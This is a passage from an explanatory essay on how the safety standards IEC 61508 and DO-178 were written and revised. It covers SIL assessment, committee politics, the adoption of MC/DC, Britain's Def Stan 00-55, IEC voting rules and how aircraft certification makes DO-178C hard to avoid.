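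- SIL 4: an independent organisation

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the required degree of independence depends on factors such as how new and complex the design is. For other phases, including the hazard analysis, it depends on how many people a failure could hurt and how badly. The highest degree is stricter than the independence in DO-178C, which a close colleague can often provide. But IEC 61508 does not itself give a public authority any role in approving the result, and the IEC does not certify products. Manufacturers usually go to private companies for certification, such as exida or the TÜV companies in Germany.

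Assessors look for evidence that the developers followed the standard. A checklist from The 61508 Association (2023) includes a software development plan at every SIL, within a strategy that also covers buying, testing and modifying software. IEC 61511, the standard for the process sector, requires an assessment before start-up and at intervals during operation, such as every five years. Assessors examine samples of the documents and interview staff. According to Lundteigen, an assessment usually takes one or two people a few days to prepare, followed by a visit of a day or two.

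The third edition will add to these rules. IEC lists new requirements on independence and more detailed ones on competence among its main changes.

### Keeping the function reliable

A plant may run for 30 years, so the owner must record and classify each failure and recalculate the failure probability from experience, rather than keep relying on the failure rate assumed at the design stage. If the vessel's equipment failed dangerously twice as often as assumed, quarterly tests would give a probability of 0.0022, just above the target. Testing every two months would reduce it to about 0.0015. More frequent tests do not make the equipment more reliable, though, so at some point the owner may do better to replace it.

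While a function is out of service for repair, the owner must provide other protection and monitor it. For any modification, engineers must return to the lifecycle phase it affects. Even changing the pressure at which the valve closes may require them to revise the hazard analysis.

### A probability for hardware and a list of techniques for software

The calculated figure of 0.0011 covers only random hardware failures. The target of 0.002 applies to the whole safety function, so it leaves about 0.0009 for software faults and every other systematic failure. Ladkin and Littlewood noted that nobody has to show that the software stays within its share.

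IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows developers to claim that a function has achieved its target if they have met all the requirements. Those requirements are based on industrial experience and judgement, and critics question whether the techniques listed for a SIL produce the failure rate attached to it.

Brazendale described an incident at a computer-controlled chemical plant in which a gas valve opened without a command, a vent line ruptured and noxious gas escaped. Investigators traced this to a missing ground connection on a circuit card, which made the card respond to messages meant for another. The mistake had been there for six years, since the control system entered service, but had an effect only when the plant reached a particular combination of states. The hardware calculation would not have predicted the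 fault, because it uses component failure rates and no component had worn out.

At the lower SILs, developers could check the software's share by statistical testing. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the vessel's figure of 0.0009 would require about 3,300 realistic simulated emergencies without a software failure, while SIL 4 would require at least 30,000.

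## How joint American and European committees wrote DO-178 and its revisions

Joint committees of RTCA and EUROCAE wrote DO-178 between 1980 and 1982 and revised it three times, finishing DO-178C in 2011. The committees included manufacturers, their suppliers and the authorities that approve aircraft. The history of the four editions helps show who made the requirements demanding and who resisted stricter ones.

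### Who decides at RTCA

RTCA's members come from both government and industry. The foreword to its DO-178B, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (1992), describes RTCA's findings as recommendations, which become government policy only if the responsible agency adopts them. Boeing's Mike Elliott explained in *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011) that RTCA functioned as a federal advisory committee, an outside group that gives formal advice to an American agency. A 1972 law requires such groups to have a balanced membership and generally meet in public. The FAA could therefore ask RTCA for guidance and help write it, but still reject the result.

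Volunteers drafted the text in working groups, each with its own topic. The whole committee then voted on it at plenary sessions, and a governing body within RTCA had to approve the finished document. At the front of DO-178B, RTCA printed a dictionary definition of "consensus" as general agreement or accord. In practice, the document could go ahead even when some members were outvoted. Elliott remarked that the meaning of "consensus" changes the longer the effort lasts.

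### Two editions that left too much open

RTCA set up Special Committee 145 (SC-145) in May 1980 to write the first edition. By October, EUROCAE's Working Group 12 (WG-12) had its own document ready to publish, but EUROCAE held it back so that the two organisations could agree on common guidance. DO-178 appeared in January 1982, and the European edition, ED-12, followed shortly after.

The first edition was a collection of best practices. According to Elliott, applicants were told to meet its intent, but it contained no specific objectives and no advice on how to succeed. It classified software as critical, essential or non-essential. It connected the checking of software to the aviation regulations, but users soon agreed that it needed revision. It did not cover how developers should work, and applicants could not tell which documents the authorities would want.

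Early in 1983 RTCA formed SC-152 to revise DO-178 based on experience with it. DO-178A came out in 1985, and EUROCAE published the same technical content as ED-12A. It set rigorous requirements for the development process and its documentation. Many of the companies using it were putting software in their equipment for the first time. Elliott reports that these companies did not understand how to satisfy DO-178A, that entire projects failed because applicants and authorities disagreed, and that authorities in different regions expected different things.

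Elliott named no projects and gave no numbers, so the scale of the failures is unclear. But RTCA gives a similar reason for the next revision, which is that people had interpreted some crucial areas differently. It also says that software technology had advanced in ways SC-152 had not foreseen. Companies had their own reason to want specific requirements, because vague guidance meant a manufacturer could finish a program and then learn that the authority wanted other evidence.

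### The committee behind DO-178B

The FAA formally asked for a revision in early 1989. A small group from the FAA, the airlines, business aircraft operators, the pilots' association and ARINC, an aviation communications company, considered and supported the request. RTCA established SC-167 that autumn, and EUROCAE revived WG-12 to work with it.

The terms of reference called for the committee to recommend "suitably rigorous techniques" and to provide criteria that would support an "objective compliance demonstration". DO-178B's tables of objectives supply such criteria by giving an applicant and an authority the same list to check.

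Roger Seeman of Boeing chaired the American side, with Michael DeWalt of the FAA as secretary. Daniel Hawkes of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority chaired the European side, with Jean-Michel Nogué of the French manufacturer Aerospatiale as secretary. Five joint working groups covered documentation, system issues, software development, verification, and configuration management with quality assurance.

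DO-178B names 268 members and their employers. The largest contingents were these:

| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| FAA | 25 |
| Boeing | 18 |
| Honeywell, a supplier of aircraft electronics | 18 |
| Civil aviation authorities of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada | 11 |

The civil aviation authorities supplied 36 members, or about one in seven. Most of the others worked for makers of aircraft, engines and equipment, and a few were consultants or academics. Littlewood and Finelli, who had each calculated how little testing can prove about highly critical software, were members, and Finelli helped lead the working group on verification.

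On these numbers, the authorities could not have won a vote by themselves, but they could refuse to accept the finished document. In November 1990, about a year into the work, their software specialists met for the first time as the Certification Authorities Software Team (CAST), to bring a consistent international position to the drafting of DO-178B. This also addressed the regional differences between authorities that had been part of the trouble with DO-178A. CAST continued after the drafting ended, and from 1998 it issued position papers on disputed points, which informed applicants but were not official policy. It has not met since October 2016.

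DO-178B, which RTCA approved on 1 December 1992, was a complete rewrite. It replaced the three categories with the five software levels and introduced the objectives that go with them. The committee also compared its text with a 1991 IEC draft on software for industrial safety systems, a forerunner of the software part of IEC 61508, and concluded that DO-178B generally satisfied the draft's intent.

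### How MC/DC became a requirement

MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure, came from John Chilenski of Boeing and Steven Miller of Rockwell Collins, an aircraft electronics supplier. Neither is on the list of committee members, which includes 18 people from Boeing and seven from Rockwell Collins. Their article, *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994), came out nearly two years after DO-178B made the measure compulsory for Level A software.

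The committee's history, printed in DO-178B, does not record who proposed MC/DC. LDRA, which sells coverage measurement tools, says its chief executive, Mike Hennell, was "instrumental" in getting several test measurement objectives into the standard, including those on structural coverage. It also claims to have participated extensively in the DO-178B and DO-178C committees. The committee list in DO-178B includes neither Hennell nor anyone else from LDRA. Hennell may still have had influence, because RTCA's meetings are open and the list may omit some contributors. But the only evidence that he did is LDRA's marketing, and the company benefits commercially from both the coverage requirement and a reputation for having shaped it.

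The committee adopted the MC/DC requirement before its purpose was widely understood. In 2001 the FAA sponsored a study by Chilenski, *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, partly because engineers generally did not understand the purpose of structural coverage. Some had claimed that MC/DC added no value because it did not find errors.

Chilenski answered that tests written from requirements rely on rules of thumb and tend to ignore how the program works inside. Suppose a program must decide whether three lengths can form a triangle and, if so, whether it is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. One programmer checks first that a triangle is possible and then finds its type. Another finds the type first, and so needs a separate check for impossible triangles in each of the three branches. A tester who tries one impossible set of lengths exercises the only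 such check in the first program, but just one of three in the second. Because both programs have the same requirements, the tester could discover the two missing tests only by measuring which parts of the code the tests exercise.

When tests written from the requirements left code uncovered, Chilenski most often found that programmers had made design decisions without documenting them. He therefore valued coverage mainly as a way to find and fix weaknesses in the development process, and only secondarily as a way to find errors. These are reasoned arguments from an engineer who had helped invent the measure. They explain why experts might have agreed to it in 1992, but they do not show that the committee had measured its benefits.

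The committee also had to define MC/DC while research on it was still under way. According to a white paper that Hayhurst and colleagues reprinted, DO-178B documented only the strict form because work on the looser "masking" form was unfinished. Applicants later used several interpretations in real certifications. Chilenski compared three of them, partly on logical expressions taken from five Level A units, and found that they detected errors about equally well. He recommended masking because it was easier to satisfy. CAST heard arguments for masking in February 2001, and the members present agreed that it should be acceptable, though they asked for changes to the white paper.

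### A revision "without raising the bar"

DO-178B remained the current edition for 19 years. RTCA and EUROCAE set up another joint committee in 1997 to deal with questions about it, but the resulting document could only clarify the text. Pothon describes how other guidance accumulated in CAST papers, FAA orders and the conditions that European authorities attached to individual projects. In the autumn of 2004 RTCA brought together American and European specialists, who concluded after three days that DO-178B needed an update. One of their aims was for a new committee to gather this scattered guidance, some of which the authorities already used, into a document approved by consensus.

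SC-205 and its European counterpart, WG-71, first met in March 2005 and planned to deliver DO-178C in 2008, as Watrous announced at the time. Their brief was more conservative than SC-167's. According to Pothon, the planners thought that DO-178B appropriately balanced the effort of complying against the confidence gained, so they wanted to modernise it "without raising the bar". The committee's directives required it to keep the objective-based approach, remain compatible with DO-178B, and consider the economic impact of changes without compromising safety. Each change had to meet a documented need, and anyone who wanted to change the number of software levels had to justify this to the governing body.

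Under an early directive, members had to minimise changes to the existing text. After many procedural discussions, the committee instead allowed them to make whatever changes current practice required.

DO-178C was about as demanding as DO-178B. Pothon classes three of the five objectives added at Level A as "hidden objectives", because DO-178B had already called for that work in its text without listing it in the tables. The other two covered a new topic, parameter data files. DO-178C also kept the MC/DC requirement, although Elliott lists the lack of any feasible alternative to it among the complaints about DO-178B.

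DO-178 became more demanding in the rounds that ended in 1985 and 1992, when vague guidance was causing trouble for everyone. Once the requirements were clear enough to work with, the committee had little interest in stricter ones. DO-178B may already have been strict enough, or companies may have been unwilling to agree to more. The committee never had to find out which, because it had been instructed not to make the requirements stricter.

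The terms of reference also asked for a written rationale for every objective. The committee had meant to produce this early, to help resolve arguments about the wording, but it came too late for that and went into DO-178C's companion document.

### The dispute over object-oriented software

The hardest arguments concerned new technology, such as object-oriented programming. This organises a program into classes, which combine data with the operations that act on it. A programmer can derive a new class from an old one, keeping some operations and replacing others. This saves work but complicates testing, because code that worked with the old class may fail with the new one.

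Elliott gives the example of a class that controls speed. Its operation for adjusting the speed guarantees that the speed is not zero after any positive adjustment. Another part of the program relies on this guarantee when it divides distance by speed to calculate travel time. Later, a programmer derives an automatic version of the controller that sets the speed with a different operation and makes the old one do nothing. If the rest of the program still calls the old operation, the speed stays at zero and the division fails.

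Specialists from NASA, Boeing, the equipment maker BF Goodrich and elsewhere had worked on a handbook about such problems from 2000 to 2005. A subgroup of SC-205 was supposed to correct and expand it, but the members fell into what Elliott calls "substantial discord" and had made little progress after two years. At a plenary in Vienna, the subgroup got new people, abandoned the handbook and started again from type theory, the study of which values and operations a program may combine. Three compiler specialists brought the necessary background.

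The new approach gave the subgroup a general rule: whatever can be proved about objects of a class must also hold for objects of any class derived from it. The automatic speed controller breaks this rule. A plenary in Paris approved the supplement's main text in October 2009, but a year later some members were still trying to reopen it. The work also finished later because of disagreement over the supplement on model-based development, in which engineers draw a model of the software and tools can generate code from it.

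In this case, a consensus process open to everyone made progress only after its participants changed who did the drafting and found a theory they could use to settle arguments. This account comes from Elliott, an insider who favoured the new direction, and supporters of the handbook might tell it differently.

### Votes that did not count and vendors that did

A second dispute was over whether to merge DO-178B with DO-278, its sister standard for ground software such as air traffic control systems. Tom Ferrell (2008) complained in *Perspectives* that the plenary had repeatedly voted to merge them, but that RTCA's Program Management Committee had overruled it at the urging of SC-205's own chair. Ferrell, a consultant who had helped draft SC-205's terms of reference, called the committee "fundamentally broken".

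By Ferrell's account, the FAA's representatives on the governing committee argued that suppliers of ground systems were less mature and might be unable to meet the stricter objectives for aircraft. Ferrell replied that inexperienced suppliers need stricter rules, and attributed the decision to politics and economics. Pothon gives another reason, that some companies feared side effects on projects already using DO-278. Ferrell was on the losing side, but the episode complicates the picture of authorities pressing for safety against reluctant companies, because the FAA's representatives defended separate, less demanding requirements for ground software against the majority of a committee full of industry members.

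Critics also thought that the FAA had let companies take the lead. The trade journalist Charlotte Adams reported in *Embedded Avionics* (2012) that the committee had gone into so much detail about writing code that the FAA, which is not staffed by coding experts, risked delegating too much. Companies that sell software tools were heavily involved, and some participants felt that the guidance on model-based development had tilted the market. One participant said, "I did not see FAA exercise a lot of control." FAA officials told Adams that they knew of these concerns and were working to address them.

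Mark Lillis, an engineering director at the equipment maker Goodrich, described closer supervision in *Perspectives* (2012), with experts from the authorities sitting in each team and giving prompt feedback on every proposal. The committee had more than 100 active members and considered comments on the final draft from hundreds of other members and the public. Lillis's account and Adams's can both be true, because an official can attend every meeting and still depend on a vendor's engineer to explain the subject. Adams relied mostly on unnamed participants, though, and the complaints concerned the new supplements more than the core objectives.

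RTCA approved DO-178C and its supplements in December 2011, about three years late. Some of the industry insiders Adams consulted rated the package about seven out of ten. Elliott had heard "rumblings" about a DO-178D before DO-178C was finished.

### Britain's standard requiring formal methods

Britain's Ministry of Defence, by contrast, could set software requirements without first winning a vote among suppliers. Its Defence Standard 00-55 applied to safety-critical software in equipment that the ministry bought, so the ministry could write the requirements into contracts. Work on the standard began within the ministry in the early 1980s, according to the history *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. A draft followed in 1989 and an interim standard in 1991. The draft was controversial mainly because it demanded formal methods, and so mathematical proof.

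The ministry consulted on the draft, and in April 1989 a defence minister told Parliament that the consultation would settle how far formal methods should be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The interim standard kept formal methods central. DO-178B, published a year after the interim standard, listed them only among the alternatives that an applicant could propose. The ministry knew of the aviation work because two of its employees sat on the committee that wrote DO-178B.

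In *Thoughts from the DO-178C committee*, Daniels (2011), a member of that committee, compared how the two standards came about. Daniels asked whether standards should be aspirational or based on consensus, and whether large teams should write them, so that every point of view is heard, or small teams, which can produce a more coherent text. Daniels left both questions open for the ministry, which was then reconsidering its safety standards.

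By that time the ministry had already given up 00-55. In January 2005 it released a new issue of 00-56, its general standard for safety management, which moved from mandating specific processes to setting goals, as Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*. In April it declared 00-55 obsolete. According to a later note in the catalogue entry for the UK Ministry of Defence's *DEFSTAN 00-55(PT2)/2(1997)*, new equipment no longer required the standard, though the ministry kept it for equipment already in service. The timing suggests that the ministry dropped 00-55 because its general policy on prescriptive rules had changed, not because it had found that formal methods had failed.

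This comparison has only one case on each side, and the standards differed in more than their authorship, but it is some evidence against assuming that a public body acting alone will write the more durable rule. The ministry could demand formal methods, and later stop demanding them, without its suppliers' agreement. DO-178B was harder to change because authorities and companies on two continents had to agree. That difficulty stopped SC-205 from making the standard stricter, but it also protected costly requirements such as MC/DC.

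The ministry later missed having a software standard. People had expected 00-56 to fill the gap, but according to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), several attempts to give suppliers suitable guidance failed. Meanwhile, 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry decided to bring it back for clarity and consistency in procurement. In a bulletin, the UK Ministry of Defence (2015) told staff about a new interim issue covering the safety of "programmable elements" in defence systems.

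## How British and German guidance became IEC 61508

Britain's Ministry of Defence could impose software rules on its suppliers because it was their customer. The workplace regulator, HSE, had no such contracts, so it began with advice. In 1981 it issued a booklet, "Microprocessors in Industry", on how computer control would change the usual approaches to industrial safety. In 1987 it issued fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems, meaning computer-based control and protection equipment. According to Brazendale, feedback on the guidelines showed that people wanted a generic standard that every industry could use, and this led to the work on IEC 61508.

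HSE was reacting to poor work as well as to new technology. HSE's Ron Bell wrote the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) while IEC 61508 was still a draft. It lists problems from the early years of computer control. Companies had planned the change badly and specified inadequate safety requirements. Some had not properly checked their documents against the equipment in the plant, and there were justified doubts about staff competence. Better electronics would not have solved these problems, which helps explain why HSE wanted rules on how companies organise safety work.

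### Germany's requirement classes

Germany developed similar ideas in a different way. Industrial Automation India's *Life before IEC/EN 61508* (2023), an account from the German device maker Pepperl+Fuchs, starts in the 1960s with VDI/VDE 2180, an engineering guideline for plant owners on defining responsibilities, setting limit values and running functional tests. In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, overheated and released dioxin over 1,800 hectares. Germany issued an ordinance on hazardous incidents in 1980, and the guideline's 1986 edition introduced a way of classifying operating and safety equipment.

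The Seveso accident helps explain why Germany tightened its rules, and Pepperl+Fuchs presents IEC 61508 as the accident's eventual result. But HSE was worried about protection that depended on a computer, which was a different problem from the one at Seveso, where the plant had no automatic cooling or warning system.

The next German document, DIN V 19250, came out in 1989. The "V" marks a pre-standard, which the German standards body publishes without giving it the status of a full standard, and DIN V 19250 never became a full standard. It introduced the risk graph, a branching diagram for judging risk without calculating it. Engineers decided how severe the harm would be, how often people were in the danger area, whether they could escape, and how likely the event was. Each answer selected a branch, and the last branch led to one of eight requirement classes, abbreviated AK in German.

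Pepperl+Fuchs matches the classes to SILs like this:

| German requirement class | SIL | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|
| AK 2 and 3 | 1 | Minor damage to plant and property |
| AK 4 | 2 | Major damage to plant, injuries |
| AK 5 and 6 | 3 | Injuries and some deaths |
| AK 7 | 4 | Disaster, with many deaths and severe pollution |

The lowest and highest German classes have no corresponding SIL. The harm column is only a rough guide, because a SIL also depends on how often the danger arises and what other protection exists. The vessel in the earlier example moved between SIL 1 and SIL 3 even though the consequences of a burst stayed the same. Unlike SILs, the German classes ranked risks without specifying failure probabilities.

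### Certificates based on a draft

A companion document, DIN V VDE 0801, dealt with computers in safety systems. Germany published it as a draft in 1990, and it was still a draft in 1995. By then, Brazendale reported, Germany's TÜV companies were already using it to give "certification" to safety controllers. (The quotation marks are Brazendale's.)

exida, which competes with them, recalls that VDE 0801 "was considered law in Germany" and that many other countries used it. Formally it was nothing of the kind. But testers needed criteria, manufacturers wanted certificates to show their customers, and a draft served both purposes. Pepperl+Fuchs developed and certified products for every standard in the DIN V 19250 series. Companies like this had already paid to meet German rules, which gave them a reason to want an international standard that resembled those rules.

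### Two working groups and several traditions

In 1985, before HSE's guidelines came out, the IEC set up a task group to find out whether a generic standard for programmable systems was feasible. The demand Brazendale describes may therefore have strengthened the project, but it did not start it. The task group's work led to Working Group 10, which dealt with whole systems. Working Group 9 was already dealing with software, and the DO-178B committee compared its own text with that group's 1991 draft.

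The two groups produced a single standard, known in draft as IEC 1508, with the hardware requirements in Part 2 and the software requirements in Part 3. They also widened its scope from computers to all electrical safety equipment. *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications* (Wilson and Black, 1997) explains that the standard grew out of concern about software but also applies to "the humble relay".

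HSE staff were prominent in this work. The ILO Encyclopaedia's contributor page *Bell, Ron* lists Bell as a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety. Britain still runs the secretariat of the subcommittee responsible for the standard. Regulators worked with industry. Wilson came from HSE and Black from the oil company BP, whose plants would have to apply the standard.

People disagree about which country contributed most. Much of the published history comes from HSE employees, who were well placed to notice HSE's part in it. exida's version gives more credit to VDE 0801 and to the committee behind S84, an American standard for process plants from the Instrument Society of America (ISA). In that version HSE had "some influence", and its studies of accident causes promoted the idea of a safety lifecycle. The accounts are easier to reconcile if each tradition mainly shaped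 a different part of the standard:

- **Britain** pressed for the lifecycle and for requirements on managing safety, supported by HSE's analysis of 34 incidents.
- **Germany** supplied the risk graph and a model for the hardware requirements. Brazendale found Part 2 similar in concept to the hardware parts of VDE 0801.
- **The United States** supplied another way of choosing a SIL, a severity matrix from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineers' organisation. Brazendale described the ISA standard as closely aligned with the IEC draft but less concerned with safety management.
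- **EWICS**, the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems, was a pre-standards group, in which researchers and engineers from several countries wrote guidelines that official committees could build on. It published a directory of software safety techniques in 1990, and Part 7 of IEC 61508 has a similar catalogue.

The drafts show that the groups were still working out how to combine rules with calculation. Under the 1995 draft, designers could justify their hardware either by calculating its reliability or by checking it against a table. For a SIL 1 function, the table allowed a single controller whose self-checks had low coverage if staff tested it every month, or one with high coverage if they tested it every four years. For SIL 2, a single controller needed high coverage and a test every six months. The finished standard requires designers both to calculate reliability and to satisfy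 the fault-tolerance rules.

Another provision in the 1995 draft barred anyone from claiming SIL 3 or SIL 4 on the basis of a theoretical prediction alone. The components had to have been widely used in comparable systems and environments, with accurate failure data of their own. Taken literally, this would have kept manufacturers from claiming the top two levels for newly designed devices. Pepperl+Fuchs says that manufacturers now generally develop new products to the standard and get them certified, even for applications with no operating record.

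### What the countries disputed

Wilson and Black report that most of the difficult arguments were not technical. Laws about risk and companies' relationships with regulators differed between countries, and practice varied between industries. Owners of existing plants also worried that they might have to meet the new standards.

The working groups settled most of these disputes through "careful selection of words", which let people meet the essential requirements in several ways. Where countries or industries preferred different methods, the drafters often put the alternatives in an informative annex, as non-binding guidance. For example, Part 5 offers the German risk graph, the American severity matrix and numerical methods for choosing a SIL. Brazendale added that engineers could instead use the fatal accident rate, a measure already common at major hazard sites.

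One drawback of this solution was that two owners with identical vessels could follow the same standard, use different methods and arrive at different SILs. Wilson and Black warned readers not to assume that all the options were equivalent, or that each satisfied the law in every country. But the flexibility mainly concerned how much safety to aim for, not the work each SIL required.

The working group also disagreed about safety management, which some countries thought lay outside its remit. Wilson and Black describe an accident that helps explain why HSE cared about the subject. Designers had programmed the computer at a chemical plant to increase the cooling water just after a catalyst entered the reactor, but to leave every setting unchanged and sound an alarm whenever a fault occurred. One day a fault occurred after the catalyst had entered but before the cooling water increased. The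 computer held the water at its old rate, the reactor overheated, and the relief valve discharged the contents into the air.

The computer followed its specification. The company had carried out a hazard analysis, but either the analysis was not thorough enough or the analysts had made wrong assumptions about how the programmer would read the specification. A standard that covered only equipment could not have addressed either problem. The drafters kept the requirements on management but reworded several paragraphs to make clear that the requirements covered only the management of the technology. They also changed the title to "Management of functional safety".

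Other arguments were about scope. Supporters of a wider standard wanted it to cover protection of the environment and company property as well as people. They argued that engineers would benefit from one guide, and that a larger market for equipment with defined integrity levels would make the equipment cheaper. Opponents replied that protecting property was each company's business. The 2025 draft of the third edition reflects a compromise. It covers harm to people and the environment, and says companies could also use the standard to protect equipment or products.

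Wilson and Black also discussed the draft's limit on the reliability that owners could claim for an ordinary control system. Such systems were often very reliable because production managers demanded it. Owners could avoid the limit by treating the control system as a safety system. Wilson and Black thought this could sometimes be worthwhile, and expected significant resistance in the process industry.

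### How the IEC votes

National committees, rather than the people who draft it, decide whether an IEC standard passes. Each country's committee has one vote, so a company that wants to change the text has to persuade its own country's committee first. In Britain, The 61508 Association, an industry body, nominates members to the committee that decides the British position on IEC 61508.

The IEC shares its procedural rules with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). As ISO explains them, a draft passes the main vote only if it meets two conditions:

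- At least two-thirds of the participating members, the countries that have committed themselves to active work on the subject, vote in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all the votes are negative, including those of countries that took no part in the drafting.

The second condition is often harder to meet. If 30 participating countries vote and no others do, 20 votes in favour satisfy the first condition, but eight votes against stop the draft. A fairly small group of countries, though not just one or two, can therefore block a requirement it finds intolerable. The rules help explain why the drafters so carefully worded anything that touched national law.

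By 1997 Parts 1, 3, 4 and 5 were draft international standards, and Parts 2, 6 and 7 were one stage behind. The first group was published in 1998 and the rest in 2000, so the software requirements appeared two years before the hardware requirements. The standard then replaced some of the guidance that had inspired it. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reported that IEC 61508 had replaced HSE's guidelines as the basis for designing safety systems in Britain, although HSE had not yet amended them. In Germany it replaced DIN V 19250 and VDE 0801.

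### What "basic safety publication" means

The IEC designated the first four parts of IEC 61508 a basic safety publication. IEC's *The preparation of safety publications and the use of basic safety publications* (2019) defines this as a publication on one aspect of safety that applies to many electrical products and is crucial for keeping other publications consistent. The designation is meant to prevent the IEC's many committees from writing overlapping or contradictory safety rules.

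IEC 61508's status as a basic safety publication imposes duties on standards committees but not on companies. A committee writing a standard for railway equipment, for example, must use IEC 61508 if its subject includes electrical safety systems. The 2025 draft lists 21 other IEC committees with an interest in it, including those for railways, nuclear instruments and household appliances. The committee that owns a basic safety publication must also work with the committees that will use it and monitor how they use it.

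The standard (IEC, 2010) requires committees to use the four parts "wherever applicable", but no requirement applies to a product unless the committee responsible for that product refers to it or includes it. A committee can therefore take the general approach and leave out particular requirements. Omron's *What Is A Basic Safety Publication?*, which quotes the IEC, puts the obligation more strongly, stating that committees "will have to use" the four parts.

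The status does not extend to medical equipment that follows the IEC's own medical standards, to systems that need less than SIL 1, or to low-complexity systems. Wilson and Black mentioned a possible separate standard for low-complexity systems in 1997, when the drafts were nearly finished.

Even with these limits, the status let the IEC require its own committees to start from IEC 61508, though the IEC could not make factory owners use it. DO-178 never needed such a status because aviation had a small number of authorities who could recognise a single document. Industry had dozens of sectors with different regulators, or none that dealt with software.

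### The second edition

The IEC began revising the standard in 2002 and published the second edition in April 2010. By then many companies had trained staff and certified products under the first edition, so the drafters had to weigh the benefit of each new requirement against its cost to users. *Introduction to IEC 61508* (Bell, 2005) discusses some of the issues in the revision. The committee revising DO-178B faced a similar choice in the same years, and had instructions not to make its requirements stricter.

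The IEC drafters made some requirements stricter in the second edition. According to exida, they filled gaps in the first edition, strengthened the provisions on staff competence, and tightened the calculation of measures such as the safe failure fraction, which helps determine the highest SIL a device may have.

A small change to that calculation could lower the SIL that a manufacturer was allowed to claim. Suppose a complex device has 100 failures in a given number of hours, of which 80 are safe or quickly detected. Its safe failure fraction is 80%, which allows SIL 1 without a backup. Suppose it also has 150 failures that have no effect on the safety function, such as a dead indicator light. Under the first edition, the manufacturer could count these as safe, which raised the fraction to 230 out of 250, or 92%, and the permitted level to SIL 2, even though the device was no safer. The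 second edition excluded these failures, so the same device would be limited to SIL 1.

### The third edition

The third edition has taken even longer. The IEC circulated a first full draft to national committees in October 2022 and held a vote on a later draft between February and May 2025. Final voting on Part 1 and the software part closed on the same day, according to IEC (2026). If the third edition appears in early 2027 as expected, users will have worked with the second for almost 17 years.

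Most of the changes add detail to the existing approach. The rules on independence now cover people who check and validate the work during a project, as well as those who assess it. In the software part, IEC lists new requirements for the tools developers use and for repeating tests after a change. While designing the software's architecture, developers must also analyse how the software could fail. The second edition left that analysis to the functional safety assessment, by which time changing the design may be expensive.

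Cybersecurity was more contentious. The standard requires engineers to consider malicious actions in the hazard analysis but refers them to other documents for protective measures. Ladkin, who chairs the German committee that follows this work, cut back on drafting in December 2019 because of how the IEC was handling the subject. Ladkin attributed this to large companies manoeuvring to avoid responsibility and liability. Ladkin thought a senior safety engineer from a very large company was plainly wrong to claim in one discussion that nothing effective could be done about Triton, malware that attackers had used against a plant's safety controllers.

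This is one participant's view, and there may be other reasons for keeping security in separate standards, such as the different expertise it requires. But if Ladkin is right, companies on the committee resisted most strongly where a new requirement would have made them answerable for attacks by outsiders. Disagreement among the experts held up better guidance on judging software from its operating record. Almost everyone agreed that the existing guidance was inadequate, but they could not agree on what to add. A German group that Ladkin set up in 2016 to work on the problem fell apart.

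## How aircraft certification makes DO-178C hard to avoid

RTCA and EUROCAE could only recommend DO-178C. It is hard to avoid because a manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service without a type certificate, the certification authority's approval of the design. The FAA issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the whole design, including its software, meets the airworthiness rules.

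### From the airworthiness rules to DO-178C

The central American rule for airliner systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its current text, which CustomsMobile reprints, requires essential equipment to perform as intended in the conditions the aircraft will meet. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure, while hazardous failures must be "extremely remote". The training firm Sassofia (2024) explains that the European counterpart, CS 25.1309, contains the same requirements. Neither rule defines these terms numerically, and the familiar limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from guidance on how to comply.

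Section 25.1309 does not mention software. A separate rule on engine controls does, but it only requires applicants to minimise software errors by a method the FAA approves. The maker of a flight-control program must therefore help show that a crash is extremely improbable, which testing cannot demonstrate.

The FAA fills the gap with Advisory Circular 20-115, which recognises DO-178 as an acceptable means of compliance. The first version, from 1982, did little more than draw attention to DO-178. New versions followed for DO-178A in 1986, DO-178B in 1993 and DO-178C in 2013, the last of them 19 months after RTCA approved DO-178C (FAA, 2013). In 2017 the FAA and EASA issued closely matched versions, AC 20-115D and AMC 20-115D, after two years of joint work with industry associations, according to Aviation Today (2017).

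| | United States | European Union | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness requirement | 14 CFR 25.1309 | CS 25.1309 | Binding in the United States; binding in the EU once it is part of the agreed basis for certifying a product |
| Authority's guidance on software | AC 20-115D | AMC 20-115D | Not binding |
| Consensus standard | DO-178C | ED-12C | None of its own |

If an error in the flight-control program could make the aircraft crash, the program is Level A. The applicant shows that it has met the 71 objectives, and the authority accepts this as evidence for the software's part in meeting 25.1309. The circular thus lets applicants use evidence that is mostly about development work to address a legal requirement about failures in flight.

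### Why applicants rarely choose another method

The FAA circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls DO-178C "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. But a company that chooses DO-178C must follow every part of the circular that applies, so it cannot skip the objectives that are expensive to meet.

In Europe, a company that wants to use another method must show that the method satisfies the airworthiness rules and, under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), that it provides a level of software safety equivalent to DO-178C's. Companies that do not use DO-178C are therefore still judged against it. EASA must also approve the alternative for each product, so a company has to make its case again for each new aircraft.

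Recognised standards also save time. In the webinar slides *Webinar Task Force SW&AEH "Abstraction Layer"*, Duvivier and colleagues from the authorities and industry (2024) explained that without such standards, both sides would fall back on subjective judgement and "endless discussions". They also wanted a level playing field between companies. Applicants have good reason to agree, because a dispute over one program can delay approval of a whole aircraft.

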